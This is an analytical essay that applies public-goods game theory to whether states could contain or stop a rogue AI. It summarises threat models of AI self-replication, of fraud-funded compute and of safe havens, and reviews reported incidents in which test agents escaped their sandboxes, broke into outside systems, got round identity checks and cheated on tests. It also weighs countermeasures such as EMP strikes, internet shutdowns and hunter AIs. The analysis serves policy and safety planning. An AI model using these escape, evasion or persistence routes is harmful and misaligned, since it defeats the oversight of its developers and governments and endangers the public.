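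Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, first tested Hirshleifer's claim that best-shot goods suffer most from free riding. People played under the sum, weakest-link and best-shot rules. When they moved in turn, their behaviour strongly confirmed the theoretical predictions under all three. When they made sealed bids simultaneously, which is harder because nobody can see what the others have done, they still made some progress towards the ideal outcome.

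A later experiment gives an idea of how one-sided the best-shot game becomes. Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, recruited 126 people from economics courses at the University of Wisconsin. They played in pairs for 14 rounds, usually with a new partner each time, each choosing how many investment units to buy at 10 cents apiece. In two versions the pair's total counted. Both players chose at once in the first, and one player, called Red, chose first in the second. In the third version Red chose first, but only the larger purchase counted.

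Red valued the good slightly more than the other player, Blue. Alone, Red would have bought 9 units and Blue 8. In the best-shot version, Red can buy nothing and leave Blue to choose between paying for 8 units and going without. If both are selfish, Red earns $1.14 and Blue 35 cents. Under the sum rule, the theory predicts the same result when Red moves first, but if both choose at once, it predicts that Red will pay for everything.

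In the last five rounds, 61 per cent of the best-shot pairs reached exactly the predicted outcome. Under the sum rule, only 17 per cent did when Red moved first and 1 per cent when both moved at once. Of the 21 people who played Red in the best-shot game, 10 never bought anything in those five rounds.

Andreoni and colleagues attribute the difference to fairness and to the alternatives the players had. Under the sum rule, two people who each buy four units split the cost of eight, and many pairs divided the cost fairly evenly. Under the best-shot rule, two people who each buy four units still have only four, so one of them has wasted the money. Because sharing is pointless, people seem more willing to accept one player paying for everything.

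The good did get supplied, which is encouraging. In the last five rounds the best-shot pairs averaged 7.3 units, about the same as the pairs under the sum rule. But 17 units would have maximized the two players' combined earnings, and a contributor who considers only their own benefit stops at less than half of that. A state that built a countermeasure for its own protection could also stop short, for example by skipping the tests that would make it reliable on equipment common only in other countries.

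### Do larger groups really do worse?

Diekmann's more worrying prediction is that adding players makes it more likely that nobody acts. Two-player games cannot test this, but *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) did, using laboratory groups of several sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but it also became rarer for nobody to volunteer, contrary to the theory. The drop in each player's willingness to volunteer was too small to offset the greater number of players.

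Goeree and colleagues explain this by adding noise to the equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, people choose the better option more often than the worse one, but not every time, and they make worse mistakes less often. This reverses the prediction for very large groups. A player who volunteers unnecessarily loses at most c, so each player has some minimum chance of volunteering however large the group is. In a large enough group, somebody will almost certainly volunteer.

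The usual formula for this kind of noise shows how quickly that happens. Each player's chance of volunteering is at least 1/(1 + exp(c/μ)), where c is the cost of volunteering and μ is the amount of noise. When the cost is three times the noise, this minimum is 4.7 per cent. In a group of 100 players, the chance that nobody volunteers is then below 1 per cent.

People also differed a good deal in how often they volunteered, and *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) offers a possible reason. In Guha's model, some players dislike ambiguity, meaning they prefer to avoid gambles with unknown odds. The chance that somebody acts may fall at first as a small group grows, but it reaches certainty in larger groups, where some people always volunteer and others never do.

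For a rogue AI, this makes the best-shot argument stronger than Diekmann's equilibrium would suggest. Any of 193 governments might act out of pride, because an election is near, or because one minister insists on it. The comparison is weakest on cost, because the volunteers in these experiments risked a small payment, while a state that acted might have to damage its own economy. The larger c is compared with the noise, the smaller the minimum chance of volunteering. When c is ten times the noise, that chance is less than 1 in 20,000, and even 193 states are too few for impulse to make much difference. Impulse could also lead a government to use a countermeasure by mistake.

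### The obvious volunteer

The volunteer's dilemma hardly arises with Barrett's asteroid. In the commentary for Resources, the asteroid will hit in 25 years and almost certainly drive humanity extinct, and engineers know several ways to alter its orbit. The benefit of acting is so large compared with the cost that c/b is close to zero, and the chance that nobody acts is never greater than c/b. If deflecting the asteroid cost a state a millionth of what its survival was worth, the chance that none of 193 identical states acted would be less than one in a million, even if they could not talk to each other.

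Real states differ, which usually makes the choice of volunteer easier. Varian's model can show how different they have to be, if the largest effort now counts instead of the smallest. One state in the earlier example values success at 100 times the cost of a unit of effort, and the other at only 10 times. If the second state did the work, it would stop at a reliability of 0.90. The first could raise this to 0.99 with 4.6 units of effort, an improvement worth 9 units to it. The first state will therefore do the work itself, and the second can safely do nothing.

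If the second state's ratio were 50 instead of 10, it would provide a reliability of 0.98 by itself. The first state would then gain only 1 unit by spending 4.6 to raise the reliability further, so it would prefer to leave the job to the second. Each would be willing to act alone but would rather wait for the other, so the state that can first commit to not acting has the advantage. This is how the Red players in Wisconsin got the Blue players to pay, although Red valued the good more. A great power could do something similar by announcing that it had closed its countermeasures programme. Two capable rivals of about equal size may therefore be slower to act than one state that is far ahead of everyone else.

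A larger group is also more likely to include a state that can do the job at low cost. Suppose states' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.10, as in the weakest-link example. The lowest cost averages 0.033 in a group of two, 0.009 in a group of ten and 0.0005 in a group of 193. If the state with the lowest cost does the work, reliability rises from 0.97 to 0.99 to 0.9995 as the group grows, whereas it fell under the weakest-link rule.

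More states improve the odds only if the newcomers include capable states that did not exist before. Splitting a great power could lower the odds. Suppose the world has 100 units of research effort and each project needs 20 units to start. A state with 60 units would have a 0.60 chance of success by itself, but none of ten states with 10 units each could start a project. In a best-shot defence, the size of the largest state may matter much more than the number of states.

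### Paying before the danger is certain

Real asteroid defence has depended on a few rich countries. An article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond lists the United States, the United Kingdom and the wider European Union as the most active funders. *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a National Academy of Sciences report that the United States was then the only country with an active government programme to detect and track dangerous objects near the Earth. Congress had told NASA to find 90 per cent of those at least a kilometre across, and the agency had nearly done so.

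That fits Barrett's prediction that one country would act without waiting for the others. But the blog post also argues that the asteroid risk is neglected, because a person's lifetime risk of dying in an asteroid strike is about the same as in a commercial airliner crash, yet far less is spent on the asteroid risk.

The two views are compatible, because Barrett's asteroid is already on its way and the real programme guards against one that may never come. A state that prepares is certain to pay but benefits only if the danger appears. If a countermeasure costs a thousandth of what it would be worth in an emergency, and the chance of that emergency is 1 in 100, the ratio of cost to expected benefit is 0.1, compared with 0.001 if the emergency were certain. In the volunteer's dilemma, a large group of similar states would then fail to prepare almost 10 per cent of the time. If the countermeasure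 cost a fiftieth of its emergency value, no state would prepare for its own benefit alone, although preparation would still be well worth it for 193 states together.

Timing could matter more for a rogue AI than for an asteroid. Barrett assumes 25 years between discovery and impact, enough time to design and build a defence after the danger is certain. An AI that was already spreading might leave only days, and r would then depend almost entirely on what states had paid for in advance.

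*Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016), an early attempt to apply Barrett's categories to AI, is about preventing a rogue AI rather than stopping one. Grace compares the technical problem of keeping a superintelligent AI under control to asteroid defence, and expects that governments in charge of developing such an AI would probably make a substantial attempt to solve the problem, provided they are not racing each other. In a race, they might put speed ahead of safety. The same condition would apply to countermeasures, because the researchers and computers that could produce one are largely those that a government would want for the race. So c may be highest in the states where r is also highest.

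Barrett's table of public goods, which Grace reproduces, also qualifies the asteroid example. According to the table, single best efforts often do need international cooperation to decide what should be done and who should pay, but enforcing such an agreement is not normally difficult. Only one capable government has to keep its word, and the others have to make it worthwhile for that government to do so, whereas a weakest-link agreement has to hold every government to its promise.

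## Could a rogue AI survive in a single permissive state?

The weakest-link argument assumes that a rogue AI running in even one state endangers all of them. A safe haven is a jurisdiction where the authorities cannot or will not remove the AI. The assumption holds only if one state can supply everything the AI needs to run and the AI can do serious harm with what it gets there. The evidence from 2026 is much stronger on survival than on harm.

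### What the AI would need

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, has studied this question for several years. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) traces part of AI companies' thinking to an early METR framework called "autonomous replication and adaptation". METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) then gave the first detailed account of how an AI might survive outside human control. In its scenario, the weights of a capable model escape their developer's control. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Copies of the model then earn money, use it to rent or buy more chips, and hide from the authorities.

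METR estimated that AI agents with 5 per cent of the market in one kind of email fraud, in which criminals pose as a company's managers or suppliers, would take hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents could use shell companies to get past basic identity checks, and spread across many small, hidden groups of chips. METR found no decisive barrier to any of this, though it was unsure whether spreading would add much to the damage AI agents could do.

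The rogue AI METR describes hides in states that would remove it if they found it, so it doesn't need a permissive state, though one would make most of the steps easier.

The weights are the easiest requirement for a rogue AI to meet. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the best open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Anyone can download an open model, so the weights of an AI of that kind are already available in every state. Barnett also points out that nobody has found a way to verify that all copies of a model are gone. A copy on a disk in a drawer uses no power and sends no signals, so even a government that had removed every copy could not prove it to its neighbours.

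A copy of the AI needs chips to run. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a few are enough to run it afterwards. One terabyte of weights needs thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so two eight-chip servers would hold it with some room to spare. They would draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly the average use of 17 American homes. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour for each chip, they would cost about $280,000 a year. Almost any state could supply that much computing power, and a government that wanted the AI's services could supply it for free.

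If the government is merely weak, the AI has to pay for computing power or hack into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use. The AI would not face that obstacle in a state where nobody makes such checks.

A haven has less control over the network connection. It can let the AI use domestic lines, but most of what the AI might want to reach is abroad, and other governments can watch or cut the international links. A small state also couldn't supply replacement chips. Barnett describes a supply chain in which a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, so an AI in a haven would depend on the existing stock and whatever its hosts could smuggle in. It might last for years, but its hardware would fall steadily further behind everyone else's.

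Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, groups these needs into five kinds of infrastructure: data centres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. An advanced AI would need all five to function at global scale, but some of them could be enough for it to survive in one country or region. Gruetzemacher accepts that an AI may survive the first phase of a response, as long as it can no longer operate freely. Responders must then deal with the surviving copies before relaxing the emergency measures, or the AI would resume from where it was. On this view, a haven is tolerable for a while, though under the strict weakest-link rule it is a failure from the first day.

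### Tests of self-replication

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether a model could break into a machine and set up a working copy of itself there. In one trial, they ran an open Chinese model, small enough for a single chip, on a rented machine in Canada and gave it one prompt. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention.

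The borders made no difference, but the researchers had otherwise made the task easy by giving each target one simple flaw, no defences and a suitable chip ready for use. Even so, in the main series of tests the same model succeeded in only 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, although it installed another model's weights because it had no access to its own. Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 2 of 36.

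A haven would give the AI time to try again. A model that succeeds in a third of its attempts has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent ones. Failed attempts would only delay the AI in a haven, whereas in a watchful state they might bring in the police.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026) splits self-replication into steps, such as obtaining weights, copying files between machines and starting the copy. It tests models on these steps and combines the success rates into an estimate. Self-replication also follows the weakest-link rule, because one failed step stops it, so a model can score well on each step and still often fail overall. If a model succeeds at each of five steps 90 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, it completes all five only 59 per cent of the time.

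None of these tests required a model to earn enough to cover its costs or to stay hidden for months. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents could not yet operate independently for long enough to cause a loss of control, and that persistence had appeared only in laboratories. That judgement may not hold for long, because the same passage reports that the length of task agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of about 2.7 by December.

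### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some of their usual refusals reduced, in an environment without direct internet access. The models escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to take them.

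Along the way they used publicly exposed passwords or keys to access accounts on four outside services. One account served as a relay and another stored data. So a rogue AI can gain a foothold abroad without a government's permission if one customer of an online service is careless with a password or key.

Hugging Face, the company under attack, contained the threat, though accounts of who noticed it first differ in emphasis. OpenAI wrote that its security team discovered the activity internally, and that Hugging Face had already begun containing it when the two teams made contact. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it.

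OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest intrusions happened in April. Anthropic found all three incidents on 23 and 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. It was able to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

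One of these runs shows how money and identity requirements can hold an AI back. The model tried to publish a harmful piece of software on a public registry. It needed an email address to do this, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed. It then found an email provider that did not ask for a number, and published the software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour, before the registry's automatic checks removed it. One provider with looser rules was enough to get the model past the phone number requirement, and a permissive state would matter in the same way.

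In the third case, the target was a government. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and then broke into the Medicare statistics portal of another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia address for public tip-offs, where staff found the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent and three months after the breach occurred. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that investigators had found no sign that the agent reached personal information.

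Australia is a rich country with a national cyber security centre, and it still didn't know for three months. A government cannot remove an AI it has not noticed, so p for a quiet AI may be well below 1 even in capable states, and not only where the government is unwilling or too poor to act, the case the weakest-link argument usually brings to mind.

Limbago (2026), in *When AI Escapes*, describes a debate between people who stress that the agents got round their guardrails and people who see a failure of governance, since the agents were pursuing goals that humans had set. The agents fit the broad definition of a rogue AI used here, but none of them was operating from a haven. The models ran on their developers' computers, or on machines that the developers' partners had set up for tests, and the developers could stop them. Anthropic found no case in which Claude copied itself out, and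 OpenAI found no evidence that the Medicare agent had kept access to the portal.

In the fictional scenario *Rogue Replication Timeline*, about 100,000 rogue AI copies are at work by November 2026, and some countries later welcome them as extra labour. No public report of such a population had appeared by the end of that month.

### Counting the states that matter

Nearly every country is a possible haven for an AI that can run on sixteen chips, but far fewer are if it needs thousands. University of Oxford researchers found large data centres specialised for AI in only 32 countries, according to figures published by *The New York Times* in June 2025. If each state independently has a 0.99 chance of containing the AI, the chance that every state does so is 0.72 for 32 states, compared with 0.14 for all 193.

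The capacity is far more concentrated than the number of countries that have it suggests. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz and colleagues, estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent. These shares are rough because the data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total. Barnett wrote in August 2026 that most AI chips were still in American data centres, but that the absolute number in smaller countries was growing rapidly.

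This concentration means the best hiding place may be in one of the strongest states. In May 2026 METR published a study of "rogue deployments", in which an AI sets up unauthorised copies of itself on its developer's computers. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that a model might do this because developers reward models for solving problems by whatever means they can find, and more computing power is one such means. METR also found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. Such an AI would be using some of the best chips in the world, in a country whose government would strongly want to remove it.

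### When a small haven is not enough

So far a haven has counted as a complete failure however small it is. The weaker-link and threshold rules give gentler verdicts.

Cornes (1993), in *Dyke Maintenance and Other Stories*, made an early study of weaker-link goods, where the poorest contribution matters most but not alone. Hirshleifer's ranked weights show what this does to the verdict on a haven. Suppose there are n states, and the poorest performer has a weight proportional to n, the next poorest n − 1, and so on down to 1 for the best, with the weights scaled to add up to 1. The poorest performer's weight is then

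n ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n) = 2/(n + 1)

Under these weights, if one state does nothing and the others contain the AI perfectly, the world loses 18 per cent of its protection with ten states and 1 per cent with 193. Under the strict weakest-link rule, it loses all of its protection in both cases. Other weights are possible, but under these a single haven matters less as the number of states grows, which is the opposite of the weakest-link argument's conclusion.

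Whether the weakest-link or the weaker-link rule fits better depends on how fast the AI could spread again from its haven. In the trial by Air and colleagues, each step of the chain took about 54 minutes. If every copy could produce another at that pace, one survivor would become a million in about 18 hours, and clearing the other 192 states would have achieved almost nothing. That is an extreme upper limit, because it assumes a million badly defended machines with suitable chips. If other countries had repaired the flaws that the AI relied on, the survivor could spread to few machines there, and the weaker-link rule would fit better.

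If defence is a threshold good, a haven matters only when it gives the AI enough capacity to do harm or to grow. Barnett makes the related point that some AIs might spread widely while still being far from able to cause large-scale harm.

The effect can be large. Suppose one state has 75 per cent of the world's capacity, another has 15 per cent, and thirty small states share the remaining 10 per cent equally, so that each has a third of one per cent. Each of the 32 states has an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing to contain the AI, and the AI can pool any capacity it finds in the states that fail.

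| Share of world capacity the AI needs | Failures that would supply it | Chance that it finds enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Any one state | 27.5% |
| 0.5% | Either large state, or two small ones | 5.5% |
| 1% | Either large state, or three small ones | 2.3% |
| 10% | Either large state, or all thirty small ones | 2.0% |

If the AI needs 1 per cent of the world's computing capacity, a single small haven is harmless, and most of the remaining danger comes from the two large states. Adding a state without chips would not change the danger. Money spent on making the small states more reliable would be mostly wasted, although it would be the most useful spending under the strict weakest-link rule.

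Nobody knows where the threshold is, and it probably varies with the kind of harm. A fraud operation might need only a few servers. An AI trying to train a more capable successor might need 10,000 chips or more, Barnett's figure for a frontier model, and few havens could offer that many.

The protection would also wear off over time, which can turn a threshold good into a weakest-link good. If every country's capacity grew tenfold while the AI's needs stayed the same, an AI that needs 1 per cent of today's capacity would need only 0.1 per cent of the new total. Each small state would then have more than enough, and the chance in the table would rise from 2.3 to 27.5 per cent even if no government became less competent. Better methods would also reduce the AI's needs. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of between 3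 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a task that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years.

### Conficker

Defenders have faced something like a global weakest link on the internet before. The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier, but many owners had not yet installed the patch. The worm infected millions of computers, and whoever controlled it could have used them all to send spam, steal passwords or attack a target together.

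To receive orders, machines infected with Conficker calculated a new list of 250 internet domain names each day and tried to contact them. Conficker's controller knew the same list and needed to register only one of the names. Security researchers worked out the method and began registering the names themselves. In February 2009 Microsoft, other companies, researchers and ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, announced that they were working together. They became known as the Conficker Working Group.

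The controller responded in March with a new version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, under about 110 endings, most of them national ones such as .uk or .br. Each machine would try 500 of the names. Registering them all was no longer practical, so the group had to persuade the registries that administer these endings to block the names.

One registry's refusal could have defeated the defence. If the names were spread evenly, each domain ending had about 455 a day. A controller who registered all of those under a single uncooperative registry would have had about a 99 per cent chance of reaching any given machine on the first day. Even one name would have let the controller reach 1 per cent of the machines that day.

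More than a hundred registries joined in within a few weeks, and 1 April passed without incident. *Conficker Working Group: Lessons Learned*, a review that the US Department of Homeland Security paid for, counted keeping the controller from using the domain names to take command of the infected machines as the group's greatest success. A weakest-link defence had essentially worked, even though it depended on over a hundred registries. If each registry had a 0.99 chance of cooperating, the chance that all 110 would do so was only about one in three, so each registry's chance was probably higher than 0.99. Cooperation was likely because blocking a list of names takes little effort, one organisation in each country can do it, and ICANN already knew whom to contact.

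The success had limits. The March version had reached some of the infected machines while the group was already at work. The group had closed one channel in every country, but the March version also let the machines pass files directly to each other. In April the controller used that route to send out an update that installed spam software and fake antivirus programs.

The group also did not manage to clean the machines, which the review called its biggest failure. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million were still infected six years later, although the attackers had abandoned them. It compared countries and found no visible effect from the national centres that some governments had set up to help with the cleanup. The use of unlicensed software and a country's general level of computing development explained much more of the difference.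 This is discouraging for containment. The leftover infections did little harm only because nobody was controlling them.

A rogue AI would not have that weakness. As Air and colleagues note of their replicas, each copy carries the full weights and needs nothing from outside once the transfer is complete. It could keep making its own decisions even if defenders blocked every domain name. But Conficker could run on any neglected office computer, while a large model needs chips that are expensive, conspicuous and mostly held by a few companies. Those companies are the closest equivalent to the domain registries of 2009, and there are fewer of them to persuade. By the Oxford count, American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work.

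## Could a single state stop a rogue AI for everyone?

The best-shot argument assumes that one state could make and use a countermeasure that stops the AI everywhere. The three options Vermeer examined are a good test of this assumption because the United States might be able to carry them out alone and with worldwide effect. Vermeer also briefly considered physical strikes on power and computing facilities and attacks with high-powered microwaves, but left both out because they would be hard to extend worldwide.

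Vermeer says in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people often suggest extreme measures of this kind without considering how well they would work or whether they would cause as many problems as they solved.

### Nuclear detonations in space

A nuclear weapon that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. A state would use the pulse to try to destroy the electronics that the AI runs on. The pulse might also disrupt the power grid that supplies them.

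The pulse is strong only over a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States at more than three-quarters of peak strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, and a global effect would probably take hundreds. The country would need that many suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.

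Even a strong pulse might not do enough damage. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better shielded buildings. Nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do under real conditions without setting one off, so a government would be relying on a weapon it had never tested for this purpose.

The attack would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people, who would lose power, telecommunications and computers they might need for the rest of the fight. If the AI recovered from backups, or had robots shielded from the pulse, the attack would have helped it.

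Finally, other nuclear powers would have to hold their fire. Vermeer warns that, without communication between governments and a believable signal of intent, the operation would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. This requirement follows the weakest-link rule, because any one nuclear power could start a nuclear war by firing in response. If each of the eight other nuclear-armed states had an independent 0.95 chance of holding back, the chance that all eight would do so would be about 0.66.

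If the authorities knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power to those sites and do far less harm than the pulse would. The pulse therefore makes most sense when the AI could be anywhere, which is also when the pulse would require the most weapons.

### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and to keep existing copies from working together. It would be very disruptive, since payments, emergency services and the control systems of power and water networks depend on the internet to some extent.

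The approach closest to being within one country's power is to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the American government would need help from only three allied countries. But stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and Vermeer doubts that losing the system would hinder a capable AI for long. Software can use the numerical addresses directly.

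A shutdown could instead go through the backbone providers, the large companies whose networks carry traffic between other networks. Nearly all of them would have to take part, and most are probably based outside the United States. Vermeer thinks the American providers, acting alone, might be able to isolate the United States from the rest of the world. That would give the country an inner wall like the one on Brooks's island, but it would not protect other countries.

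The remaining option is to disconnect the network physically. The world has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Shutting them down would require nearly all governments to agree and thousands of people to work at hundreds of sites. Some traffic would still get through by satellite and over private lines.

These approaches would slow or confine the AI, but none would remove it from even one computer. Somebody would then have to clear it out of each country without the internet to coordinate the work.

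### AI against AI

Vermeer's last option is to release specialised AI tools of two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

Both tools would have to be good at breaking into computers and able to compete with an opponent that adapts. The hunter would also have to stay under human control, which Vermeer suspects may be incompatible with the other requirements. If it has to wait for permission, it may lose to an AI that doesn't, but if it can act as freely as the rogue AI, it could become a second rogue AI. An off switch in the vermin would make cleanup easier, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

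The hunter would have one important advantage. Its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from many scattered machines and defend what it took.

Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, though still highly speculative. The paper does not discuss whose permission would be needed to use them. Copies of the rogue AI would be on computers all over the world, and other governments might delete a tool that entered their countries' computers uninvited, or treat it as an attack. They would have some reason to be suspicious, because a tool that can remove an AI from foreign data centres could also sabotage a rival's AI programme.

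### How the single shot comes to need other states

Vermeer draws three conclusions. Existing technical tools probably offer no reliable way to defeat a rogue AI that has spread around the world. Governments should therefore plan and coordinate before a crisis, because one country acting alone at short notice would be taking great risks with little chance of success. Prevention matters most, since there may be no way to defeat such an AI once it has spread.

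*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

All three options depend on other states. The pulse requires restraint from nuclear powers, the shutdown requires foreign companies and governments to join in, and the AI tools work only if governments leave them alone. The United States could start any of the three by itself but could not be sure of completing it.

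However, the options differ in what they require of other states. Joining a shutdown takes skill and effort, so a weak government may fail at it. Holding fire or leaving a foreign program alone takes no capacity, and a state without missiles or skilled cyber defenders could hardly interfere even if it wanted to. When other states only have to refrain from interfering, the weakest link is more likely to be a powerful and suspicious state than a poor one.

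Vermeer suggests combining the options, using AI tools first, then a shutdown to limit what remains, and the pulse as a last resort. Combining them would help less if the same kind of AI could defeat all three. Suppose a rogue AI is equally likely to be moderately or very capable, and each option has an independent 0.3 chance of stopping a moderately capable AI but no chance of stopping a very capable one. The chance that at least one option works is then about 0.33, and adding more such options could not raise it above 0.5.

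This evidence is limited because Vermeer's paper is preliminary and deals only with an AI that has already spread or soon will. One actor may be enough at an earlier stage, and in the 2026 incidents the developers could still stop their own agents. The premise of the best-shot argument may therefore hold in the first hours of an escape but no longer hold a week later.

### The WannaCry kill switch

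One person once stopped a program that was spreading around the world. On 12 May 2017, a worm called WannaCry began locking the files on infected computers and demanding a ransom. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England, the worm affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service.

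WannaCry spread from computer to computer without anyone having to open a file. It used hacking tools that unknown people had stolen from the US National Security Agency and published. Microsoft had released a patch months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old security researcher in the UK who wrote under the name MalwareTech, was supposed to be on holiday that week. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) describes how he got a sample of the worm from another researcher, ran it on a test machine and saw it try to contact an internet domain that nobody owned. He registered the domain, as he routinely did, to see where infected computers were and whether he could take control of the malware. He had registered several thousand such domains in the past year.

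Hutchins didn't know at first that registering the domain had stopped the worm. A colleague who examined the code initially thought the registration had triggered the encryption, but another researcher then reported that it had stopped the encryption. Hutchins ran the worm with the domain reachable, and nothing happened. When he blocked the domain and ran the worm again, it locked the machine.

The explanation was a short check near the start of the program, in which the worm tried to connect to the domain. If the connection failed, the worm encrypted the files; otherwise it shut itself down. Once Hutchins owned the domain and had a server answering there, every new infection that could reach the server shut itself down.

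TechCrunch, in *The sinkhole that saved the internet* (2019), reports that the domain prevented about a million infections from doing damage in the first two days. Keeping it online was harder than registering it. Criminals tried to knock it offline by flooding it with traffic from a large network of hijacked devices. French police seized two of the researchers' servers because they believed the domain was spreading the worm. Hutchins and his colleague Jamie Hankins hardly slept until Cloudflare took over the hosting four days after the attack began.

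The seizure is a small example of the danger a hunter AI would face abroad. The countermeasure looked like part of the attack to someone who did not know its purpose.

### A flaw in the attacker's design

Hutchins thought the worm's makers had included this check in a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sealed test environment that answers every request for a domain, even one that does not exist. A program can therefore contact a made-up domain and shut down if it gets an answer, which suggests that someone is studying it. Other malware had done this more safely by trying several random domains each time, but WannaCry used one fixed domain, so registering it made every copy shut down as if it were in a test environment.

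Others believed the makers had wanted a way to stop the worm if it got out of hand. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) found neither explanation satisfactory, because it was common knowledge that somebody would register the domain very quickly. If that is right, the world did not depend on one person, since many researchers were looking for domains like this one and any of them could have registered it. Free riding was not much of a problem either, because registering a domain was cheap and gave the owner useful data.

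The defence against Conficker had also relied on domain names, but that worm could use so many that the defenders needed help from more than a hundred registries. WannaCry had a single name, so one person was enough. The attackers' design made the same technique a weakest-link defence against Conficker and a best-shot defence against WannaCry.

The flaw was also easy to correct. Hutchins warned the day after the attack that the attackers could remove the check and try again. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) describes a new version that used a different domain, which Check Point registered on 15 May. That domain was receiving about one connection a second. This version was as easy to stop as the original only because whoever changed the domain had left the check in place.

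The kill switch did not remove the worm either. Two years later it was still on thousands of networks, and TechCrunch reports that the domain prevented about 60 million attempts to encrypt files in June 2019. If an infected computer lost contact with the domain, the worm could again encrypt its files. A country that cut its connection to the outside world while the worm was active inside could therefore have made the damage worse, because its computers could no longer reach the domain.

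A rogue AI might also be vulnerable to a common-cause failure. If all its copies ran the same weights, an input that disabled one might disable the rest, and a single state that found such an input could in principle stop them all. WannaCry's copies could not detect that they were failing, and a person had to release a new version, but an AI that could inspect and change its own software might repair the flaw in the surviving copies or find it before anybody else did. It might also keep copies that ran different models.

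### Who could supply a countermeasure in 2026?

If the most promising option is AI that hunts other AI, the states with the most capable models are best placed to supply it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared publicly available models on one scale on 3 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led with a score of 368. The best model whose weights anyone could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337. A closed model had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American model with public weights, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The laboratories may have had better unreleased models.

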